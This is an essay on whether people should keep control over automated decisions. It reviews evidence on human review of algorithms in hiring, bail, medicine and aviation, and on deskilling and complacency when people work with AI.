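The legal scholar Roger Brownsword discusses devices that make wrongdoing impossible in *Code, Control, and Choice* (2005). He thinks a moral community needs members who do the right thing because they see that it is right, and who could have done otherwise. In later work he distinguishes three messages that regulation can convey: that an act is wrong, that it is against a person's interests, and that it is impossible. A speed limit with a fine conveys the first two, while a car that can't exceed the limit conveys only the third. Brownsword worries that if regulators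 come to rely on making wrongdoing impossible, people will have fewer occasions to ask what they ought to do.

The obvious reply is that drunk drivers kill people. A pedestrian who is alive because a drunk driver's car wouldn't start has gained far more than the driver has lost, and the driver can't reasonably expect pedestrians to risk their lives so that she can practise self-restraint.

Mill gives some support to each side. He lets society stop people from injuring others, and says that any development they lose as a result would have come mainly at the expense of other people's development. This supports a lock that keeps a drunk driver's car from starting. But he also says that holding people to "rigid rules of justice" develops their concern for others. It is doubtful that a lock does this, because a driver whose car won't start has to walk home whether or not she would have chosen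 to follow the rule.

Someone who would never have driven drunk also keeps her own reasons for not doing so, and may hardly notice the lock. It changes what happens only for people who would have driven drunk, and it takes from them an opportunity to endanger somebody. Brownsword's worry therefore has little force against a single lock, but it has more against a whole environment of locks, in which children might grow up without ever needing to resist a temptation.

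A better objection to a single lock is that it allows no exceptions. A woman who has drunk several glasses of wine may need to drive away from a violent partner. A court could excuse her for breaking the law, but the car still won't start. People have also shown that some rules are unjust by breaking them, which they can't do if the rule is unbreakable.

### What people pay to stay in control

Economists have tried to measure whether people value control apart from what it gets them. This is difficult because someone who keeps a decision may simply expect to choose better than another person would. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a way to separate the two motives.

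They paired participants as a principal and an agent. Whoever held the right to decide picked one of two projects and chose how much effort to put in. More effort cost more but raised the chance of success. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent before handing over the decision. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

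Each arrangement also amounted to a gamble with known odds and payments. Later in the experiment, the researchers offered the principals the same gambles with no decision attached and measured the certain sum each gamble was worth to them. If control had no value of its own, the two sums would have matched. On average, principals kept the decision until the gamble from giving it up was worth about 17 per cent more to them than the gamble from keeping it.

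*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports a similar result from a quiz. Participants could bet that they would answer a question correctly or that a partner would. Based on their own estimates of who would be right, they would have earned most by betting on themselves 56 per cent of the time, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to stay in control.

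In both experiments, the alternative to deciding was to depend on another person. People may dislike that but not mind leaving a decision to a machine. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports an experiment closer to automation. Before forecasting students' test results, with a bonus for accuracy, participants decided whether to use a statistical model. About a third of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged chose the model, compared with about three-quarters of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points.

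In a second experiment, the researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts by at most 5 points, and others by at most 2. These tighter limits hardly changed how many people chose the model, although 2 points is far too few to correct a serious mistake. The wish to fix large errors therefore can't fully explain why people wanted to adjust the forecasts. Some may have hoped to make small improvements, and others may just have wanted a say.

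### Why preferences do not settle the question

These experiments measure how much people want control, not how much it is worth to them. Scanlon similarly distinguishes the value a person assigns to a choice from the value she ought to assign to it, given her aims and abilities. A diner who overrates his knowledge of wine might pay to order for himself and later regret it.

Suppose a designer reads Dietvorst and colleagues' results and adds a control that appears to adjust a forecast but secretly does nothing. Users might accept the system as readily, and be as pleased with it, as if the control worked. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, the fake control would be as good as a real one. On Scanlon's account, it gives users almost nothing because the outcome doesn't depend on what they do, and anyone who discovered the trick would have good reason to feel insulted.

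People's contentment without control doesn't settle whether choosing has a value of its own. In the film *Wall-E*, which Danaher discusses, robots carry people around a spaceship in motorised chairs and supply them with food and entertainment. A survey of the passengers might find few complaints. Mill feared this kind of contentment because he thought that people who always follow custom end up with no inclinations except for what is customary.

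This kind of argument can't be proved wrong by what people want, because it counts wanting control as evidence that control is valuable and not wanting it as evidence of damage. The claim that passengers have lost something needs separate support, such as a test of whether they can still make a decision when they have to. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. Similarly, asking people who have both chosen for themselves and delegated would be fairer than asking people who have done only one, though people with experience of both might still disagree.

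Designers also have to settle on a policy before they know each user's values. Scanlon thinks this is why moral argument about institutions relies on rough standard values that not everybody shares. Under these values, people's choice of what to wear and whom to live with counts as very important to them, and their choice of how others should live counts as much less important. By that standard, a husband has a stronger claim to choose his wife's present than a loan officer has to choose who may borrow, even if the officer would pay more to keep the decision.

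## Whether a human reviewer improves the decision

The tutors found it dull to check an AI assistant's conversations, but a university could reasonably ask them to continue if the checking helped students. Similarly, a bank might pay an officer to review its software's decisions if the review improved them. The case for review in both settings depends on whether a person who can change the machine's answer makes the result better or worse.

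Meehl compared a person working alone with a formula working alone, so his comparisons don't show whether a human reviewer improves a formula's decisions. A reviewer sees the formula's answer first and can correct its mistakes, but can also introduce new ones.

A person and a machine working together achieve *augmentation* if they do better than the person alone, and meet the harder standard of *synergy* if they do better than either alone. Suppose doctors diagnose 70 per cent of cases correctly, a program diagnoses 85 per cent correctly, and doctors using the program reach 80 per cent. The doctors and the program together achieve augmentation but not synergy. A hospital that had only doctors improves its accuracy by 10 percentage points when they start using the program, but a hospital that could let the program decide loses 5 points by letting doctors overrule it.

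### What the pooled experiments show

Some experiments count correct answers and others measure time or the quality of an essay. To pool them, researchers convert each result into *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

*g* ≈ (average of the pair − average of the comparison) / standard deviation.

A small correction stops experiments with few participants from exaggerating the difference. If people without AI average 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 65.3, then *g* is 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. A negative *g* means the pair did worse than whatever the researchers compared it with.

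The largest synthesis so far, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), pooled experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Results pooled | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The second row is based on far less evidence, because only 54 experiments tested the AI by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

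AI agents did nearly all the work of this review. They searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and copied out the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. An agent built on another company's model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the work was correct, because two models can miss the same errors.

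The experiments also differed widely, which is a bigger reason for caution. About 94 per cent of the variation in the second row reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is of little use for predicting the result in any particular job. The researchers also looked for features that went with better results. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, and people gained more when the AI's output came with an explanation. But experiments that share one feature often share others, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so these patterns still need to be tested in future experiments.

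### When the machine is the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an older analysis by the same researchers, provides more evidence on when a reviewer helps. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them on AI that classified or predicted things. On average, the human and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision, as in the arrangement considered here.

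Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Of the pooled results, the second comes closest to showing whether a human reviewer improves the decision, because it covers cases where people could change the output of an AI that was better than they were.

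Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same screens, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was 4 points worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

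The explanation is also partly arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of a machine's errors but makes 4 per cent of its right answers wrong, and she reviews 1,000 cases from each of four machines.

| Right before review | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 120 | 28 | 792 |
| 800 | 80 | 32 | 848 |
| 900 | 40 | 36 | 904 |
| 950 | 20 | 38 | 932 |

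She is equally skilled in every row, but the best machine leaves her few errors to find and many right answers to damage. If *a* is the share of cases the machine gets right, *d* the share of its errors she corrects and *s* the share of its right answers she spoils, she improves the result only when

(1 − *a*) × *d* > *a* × *s*.

If a machine is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer increases the number of right answers only if she is more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. This calculation counts all errors as equally bad. A hospital might accept many needless second scans to catch one missed cancer, so a reviewer could be worth having even if she lowers the total number of right answers. The calculation also assumes that she checks as carefully when errors are rare as when they are common, which is doubtful.

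In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much people could improve on a language model's answers. They put questions on facts, long documents, science and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small model, and to more than 420 members of the public. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the majority answer among people 49.9 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 78 per cent.

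Xu and colleagues chose between the model's answer and the people's according to how confident each was, and scored 69.3 per cent. This was 0.4 points better than the model alone, too small a gain for their study to distinguish from chance. They also tried showing people the model's two likeliest answers on questions where it was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance. Most of the improvement came from people accepting good suggestions, but a reviewer's job is to reject bad ones.

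These people had no special training. Experts would have caught more of the errors in science, and a stronger model would have made fewer. One hopeful sign was that people did slightly better than the model (83.3 against 81.7 per cent) on a set of conversations with a hidden agenda. They tended to notice manipulation, while the model noticed technical threats. However, the model's confidence did not indicate when it was wrong about deception, so nobody could have used it to choose which cases needed a person.

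A fair objection to most of these experiments is that they gave people little chance to learn when the machine fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice or feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the papers had conditions that gave such feedback. Human-AI pairs tended to do better than the better partner alone when people received both the AI's explanations and the correct answers (*g* = 0.3), but did worse than that partner when people received only the explanations (*g* = −0.31).

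None of these experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, because a reviewer who never finds out which of her changes were mistakes has no way to make fewer of them.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

People who make such decisions for a living have more practice and more at stake. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whom they liked. The firms worried most about turnover, because half of new workers left within about 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

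Workers stayed about 25 per cent longer once a site introduced the test. The test augmented managers' judgement, because managers with the test chose better than managers without it.

To test whether managers' judgement added anything to the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Across 445 managers, those whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time, even compared with colleagues at the same site who had similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

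To check whether these managers just had unusually weak green applicants, Hoffman and colleagues followed applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with the reds hired before them, passed-over greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer and passed-over yellows roughly 12 per cent longer. In the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that exceptions brought in faster workers.

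The evidence has weak points. The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions were green applicants who had turned the job down. The study also didn't randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test. And the managers were filling jobs that involved no teamwork, and they didn't work alongside the people they hired. A head chef choosing a sous-chef may well know more that a test can't measure.

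The finding is also about managers who overruled the test *often*. It is compatible with some exceptions being excellent.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Judges in the United States decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many places the law requires them to consider the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime in the meantime. Bail is a good test of human review because the aim is agreed and the forecast can be checked against what happens later.

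If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail to explain it. Banks have the same problem with the loan applicants they refuse.

A researcher who assumes that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score may underrate the judge and overrate the software. Suppose the judge detains defendants who threaten a witness in court, and the software has no data on those threats. The defendants she releases are then safer than their scores suggest, and the ones she detains are more dangerous.

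Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach them more or less at random. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100, of whom 14 offend. The researcher has the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, which leaves 80 released. If only 10 of those 80 offended, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge at the same rate of release. The researcher can make this comparison from recorded behaviour, without guessing what any detained defendant would have done if released.

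Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City records that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. They concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were a useful signal. But the study is a much larger version of Meehl's comparison. These judges weren't reviewing the algorithm's output, so it doesn't show how they would have used that output.

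Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who did have a recommendation in front of them. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic region, each judge received a report with two risk scores and a suggestion to release or detain, and could ignore it. The researchers measured each judge's effect as

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest. They set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as the judge did. Without that step, a judge who simply believed in releasing more people would look like a bad forecaster.

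Angelova and colleagues still had to estimate how the algorithm's choices would have turned out, including for people whom judges had detained. Suppose that among low-scoring defendants, judges who release 80 per cent see 10 per cent of them misbehave, and judges who release 90 per cent see 12 per cent. If the trend continues in a straight line, 14 per cent would misbehave if everyone were released. They repeated this for many cut-off scores and tried several other ways of extending the trend, with similar results. Without extending the trend, they could have considered only the extremes, in which every detained defendant would have behaved or every one would have misbehaved, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

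An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were no more experienced, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To identify these judges, a court would therefore have had to track how each judge's decisions turned out, as Meehl proposed for clinicians who claimed to have spotted an exception.

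A recommendation can also change decisions without giving a judge new information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, for instance, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release him.

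The best evidence in the judges' favour comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff calculated a risk score from nine facts, such as the defendant's age and past convictions, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same trial and found that the score did not make judges more accurate. It also found that automatically following the score's recommendations would generally have produced worse decisions than judges made with or without the score.

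This conflicts less with the mid-Atlantic result than it seems to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison used the score's recommendations unadjusted. A score that recommends cash bail too readily will do badly on that test even if it ranks people well, and the county could fix that by moving the cut-off. Still, a court that had replaced its judges with this score would probably have made worse decisions, so it isn't safe to assume that every formula is good enough to replace a judge.

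### Doctors with a machine's opinion

Medicine has an advantage over bail, because researchers can often establish the right answer for every case, whatever the doctor decided.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) explain in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own.

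The second mistake is easy to make and can matter a lot. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in a patient with the disease, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. The AI then flags the same X-ray, and its flags are also four times as likely when the disease is present. If the AI is responding to something different, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64 per cent. If it is responding to the same shadow, the flag adds no new information and her estimate should stay at 31 per cent. If she doesn't know what the AI responded to, she can't tell which figure is nearer the truth.

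Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct such mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

Doctors also gained almost nothing from using a language model that outscored them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Margondai and colleagues give the median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

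The figure for the model alone is less impressive than it looks, though, because the model did only the last step without help. Somebody had already examined each patient, decided which facts mattered and written them up, and the researchers had worked on how to phrase the question. In a clinic, the doctor does much of that herself.

Later results have been better for the doctors. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors cases that asked what to do next for a patient, where several answers may be defensible. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. They scored about the same as the model alone, so they made no measurable improvement on its performance.

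Both trials used written cases, whereas *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 real visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The roles were also reversed, with clinicians making the decisions and a language model checking their notes in the background. The model interrupted only when it found a serious problem. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found about 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of how they fared didn't differ significantly. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study, and nobody tested what the model would have done without a clinician. The study is good evidence that a machine can usefully review a person's work, but it doesn't show whether the reverse is true.

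### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer who has only the machine's information can improve on its decision by weighing that information better, but Meehl's successors found that people are rarely good at this. She needs a relevant fact that the machine lacks, and she needs to know roughly how much it bears on the outcome.

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan applicant because it estimates her risk of default at 12 per cent and the cut-off is 10. The loan officer then learns that she has just signed a contract for a better job. If such news is half as common among people who go on to default as among people who repay, her risk falls to about 6 per cent, and the officer should approve the loan. But if the software had already counted the new salary, he would be counting it twice and should leave the refusal alone. He therefore needs to see which facts the software used.

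The bail judges show how much a reviewer's performance depends on which extra facts they rely on. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed them, judges who did better than the algorithm said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and money, while those who did worse gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail. That event was vivid and new to the algorithm, but it gave the judges almost no information about the defendants they were now assessing.

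A reviewer may also change a decision because she thinks the machine is predicting the wrong outcome. Software that ranks patients by expected cost can place a sick patient too low because little has been spent on his care. A doctor who moves him up the list is right to do so, but a study that scored her on predicting cost would count the change as an error. Most of the evidence against overrides assumes that the machine is predicting the right outcome. That assumption is defensible for bail, because the law names the risks that judges may consider, but it is weaker for hiring, where a firm may want workers to do more than stay in the job.

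### A study that would settle the dispute

An ideal trial would randomly assign cases to a person alone, a machine alone, or a machine with a reviewer who can change its answer. Few existing studies have all three groups, experienced reviewers and real consequences. The trial would also need to run long enough for reviewers to learn from their results, and use a machine as good as the one the organisation would install. Studies of doctors with GPT-4 are weak evidence of how well a reviewer would catch the rarer mistakes of a much stronger model.

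Such a trial would need about 13,500 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent. Most of those cases would not help to measure the reviewer's effect, because the reviewer would agree with the machine and leave the decision unchanged.

Testing only the cases where the reviewer and the software disagree would be cheaper. When a bank's software refuses an applicant and the loan officer wants to approve her, the bank can grant the loan and see whether she repays. After a few hundred such loans, it will know whether these overrides make money. When the software approves and the officer wants to refuse, the bank can't tell from its ordinary records who was right. It could then grant a random half of these loans anyway and count the defaults. If most of the borrowers repaid, the officer was turning away good customers.

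The officer should also write down his own estimate before he sees the software's, and record the fact behind any change he makes. The bank could then find out which kinds of fact justify an override, add some of them to the software, and let officers keep acting on the rest.

A court can't release people at random when a judge thinks they are dangerous, so researchers studying bail will have to keep comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Banks and employers don't have this reason to avoid a randomised trial, since they would risk only some bad loans or some workers who leave early.

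## Whether people lose skill and become passive

A trial that lasts a few months mostly tests loan officers who learnt to judge applications before the software arrived. After ten years of reviewing the software's decisions, the same officers may have forgotten how to judge an application alone, and officers hired later may never have learnt. Others may still know how but no longer bother. Lost skill, skill that never forms and unwillingness to judge each need their own evidence, though people who fear that automation makes us passive often treat them as one thing.

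### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how people lose the ability to take over from a machine. It is mainly about process plants, where operators keep variables such as temperature and flow near their targets. Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates everything he can. He leaves them the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate, and expects them to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

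Operators need practice to take over well from an automatic system. An experienced operator changes a setting with few movements and the process goes smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Someone who has watched the system run for years may have become a novice again. If the process starts to oscillate, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last adjustment. They also take over only when something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

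An operator who takes over from an automated system also needs to know what is happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to an alarm has to act without that preparation. Operators also lose their general knowledge of the plant if they don't use it, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because people learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

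Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

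A company typically installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge thought this checking was impossible. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get almost no practice in ordinary work.

Bainbridge argued against designs that rely on a person they have left unprepared, but none of this is a case for manual control. She wanted plants to shut themselves down where that is simple and cheap. If a failure could become disastrous within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response and thought nobody should build the plant without one.

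### Why attention falls as errors become rarer

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on how people monitor automated systems. It covers *complacency*, which is checking a machine less often than it needs, and *automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A loan officer might miss a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it, or refuse a sound applicant because the software advised it, even though the applicant's file shows that the advice is wrong.

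People become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and more than 80 per cent when its reliability kept changing. Participants whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

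Some loss of attention makes sense. Let *e* be the share of a machine's outputs that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss this prevents and *k* the cost of the check, including whatever else the person could have done. Checking is worthwhile when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a check costs 2, finds 80 per cent of errors and saves 500 each time it finds one. If the machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a check is worth 20 on average. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it is worth 0.40, which is less than it costs, so a sensible person would skip it.

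But she can't observe *e* and has to guess it from experience. Each time she skips a check and sees no harm, she has a little more reason to skip the next one, even if an error harmed someone she will never meet. If the machine then gets a new kind of case and makes more errors, she will no longer be checking for them.

Results can improve even when people get worse at catching errors. Suppose a bank's old software made 500 errors in 10,000 cases and its officers caught 80 per cent, so 100 errors got through. The new software makes only 50 errors, but the officers have grown complacent and catch 30 per cent, so 35 get through. Customers are better off, but a manager who assumed that officers still caught 80 per cent would have expected only 10 errors to get through.

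### Skill that people had and lost

Airline pilots are a good test because they have worked with autopilots for decades. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported on pilots they had trained to fly on instruments and tested again after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of their position.

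In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked whether automation has the same effect on pilots who fly all the time. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours each, in a simulator and took away their automatic aids. The pilots mostly controlled the aircraft well by hand, although only two of them ever practised with all the aids off. They did much worse without the computer that handles navigation. All 16 had learnt to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it.

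| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a serious error |
|---|---|
| Fly to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error. The researchers also switched off the warning messages and blocked the airspeed sensors. All 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Eight of them set it off between 4 and 13 times.

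An experimenter asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time on full automation and 7 per cent of the time when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing keep their mental skills. Some people may also just be easily distracted, and navigate badly for that reason.

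Casner and colleagues' results don't show how much skill the pilots had lost to automation, because they didn't test pilots who had never used it or test the same pilots earlier in their careers. But Mengelkoch and colleagues tested people before and after a break and found the same difference between manual and mental skills, so lack of practice is a plausible explanation.

The best-known example of pilots failing to take over from the autopilot is Air France 447. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice probably blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flight limits. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. Each false speed reading lasted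 about a minute at most, yet the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

This is close to what Bainbridge described, since the crew had to diagnose a rare fault immediately after hours of watching. But it is weaker evidence of forgetting, because the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. The problem was also hard to recognise from the displays and warnings, because no message showed that the speed readings disagreed, and the stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed was very low, even if the aircraft was still stalling. Automation has tended to make flying safer overall, as The New Atlantis acknowledges in a sympathetic review of *The Glass Cage*, Nicholas Carr's book on what automation does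 to people.

More recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system but still did some examinations without it. Working without AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although its true size could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

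*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, looked for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians who use AI and found only this study. It points out that the study compared one period with another and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so the difference could come from the season, a change in the patients or a trend that had already begun. The doctors may also have been more tired, since the study covers 1,382 colonoscopies after AI was introduced, including those done with AI, and only 795 before.

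Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like, so a change of habit seems more likely to me. A doctor who is used to a system that marks suspicious spots may search the picture less actively on days when the system is off. If so, she might recover within a few weeks of unaided work, whereas a lost ability could take much longer to rebuild. The study ended too soon to show whether the doctors had lost skill or changed their habits.

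### Skill that never forms

Beginners are easier to study because researchers can randomly assign who gets a machine's help. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised maths problems with only their notes and textbook, and others also had one of two chatbots. One worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, a tutor version, gave hints based on teachers' advice and avoided giving away the answer. All the students then took an exam without help.

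| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with notes only | Exam score, compared with notes only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learnt less. The trial doesn't fully explain why they learnt less, because the two chatbots differed in more than one way. The researchers gave the tutor version the correct solutions, while the ordinary one got the problems wrong about half the time. Some students may have done badly because they copied answers without thinking, and others because they studied wrong ones.

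Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with 52 programmers, who wrote code using a set of tools that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one, and did not finish the task significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill programmers need to check what an AI has written. Programmers who had the assistant do the work tended to score below 40 per cent, while those who asked it to explain ideas scored 65 per cent or more. However, they chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learnt more with any tool. The experiment also covered only one short task, and someone who uses an assistant for a year may eventually learn what she missed at first.

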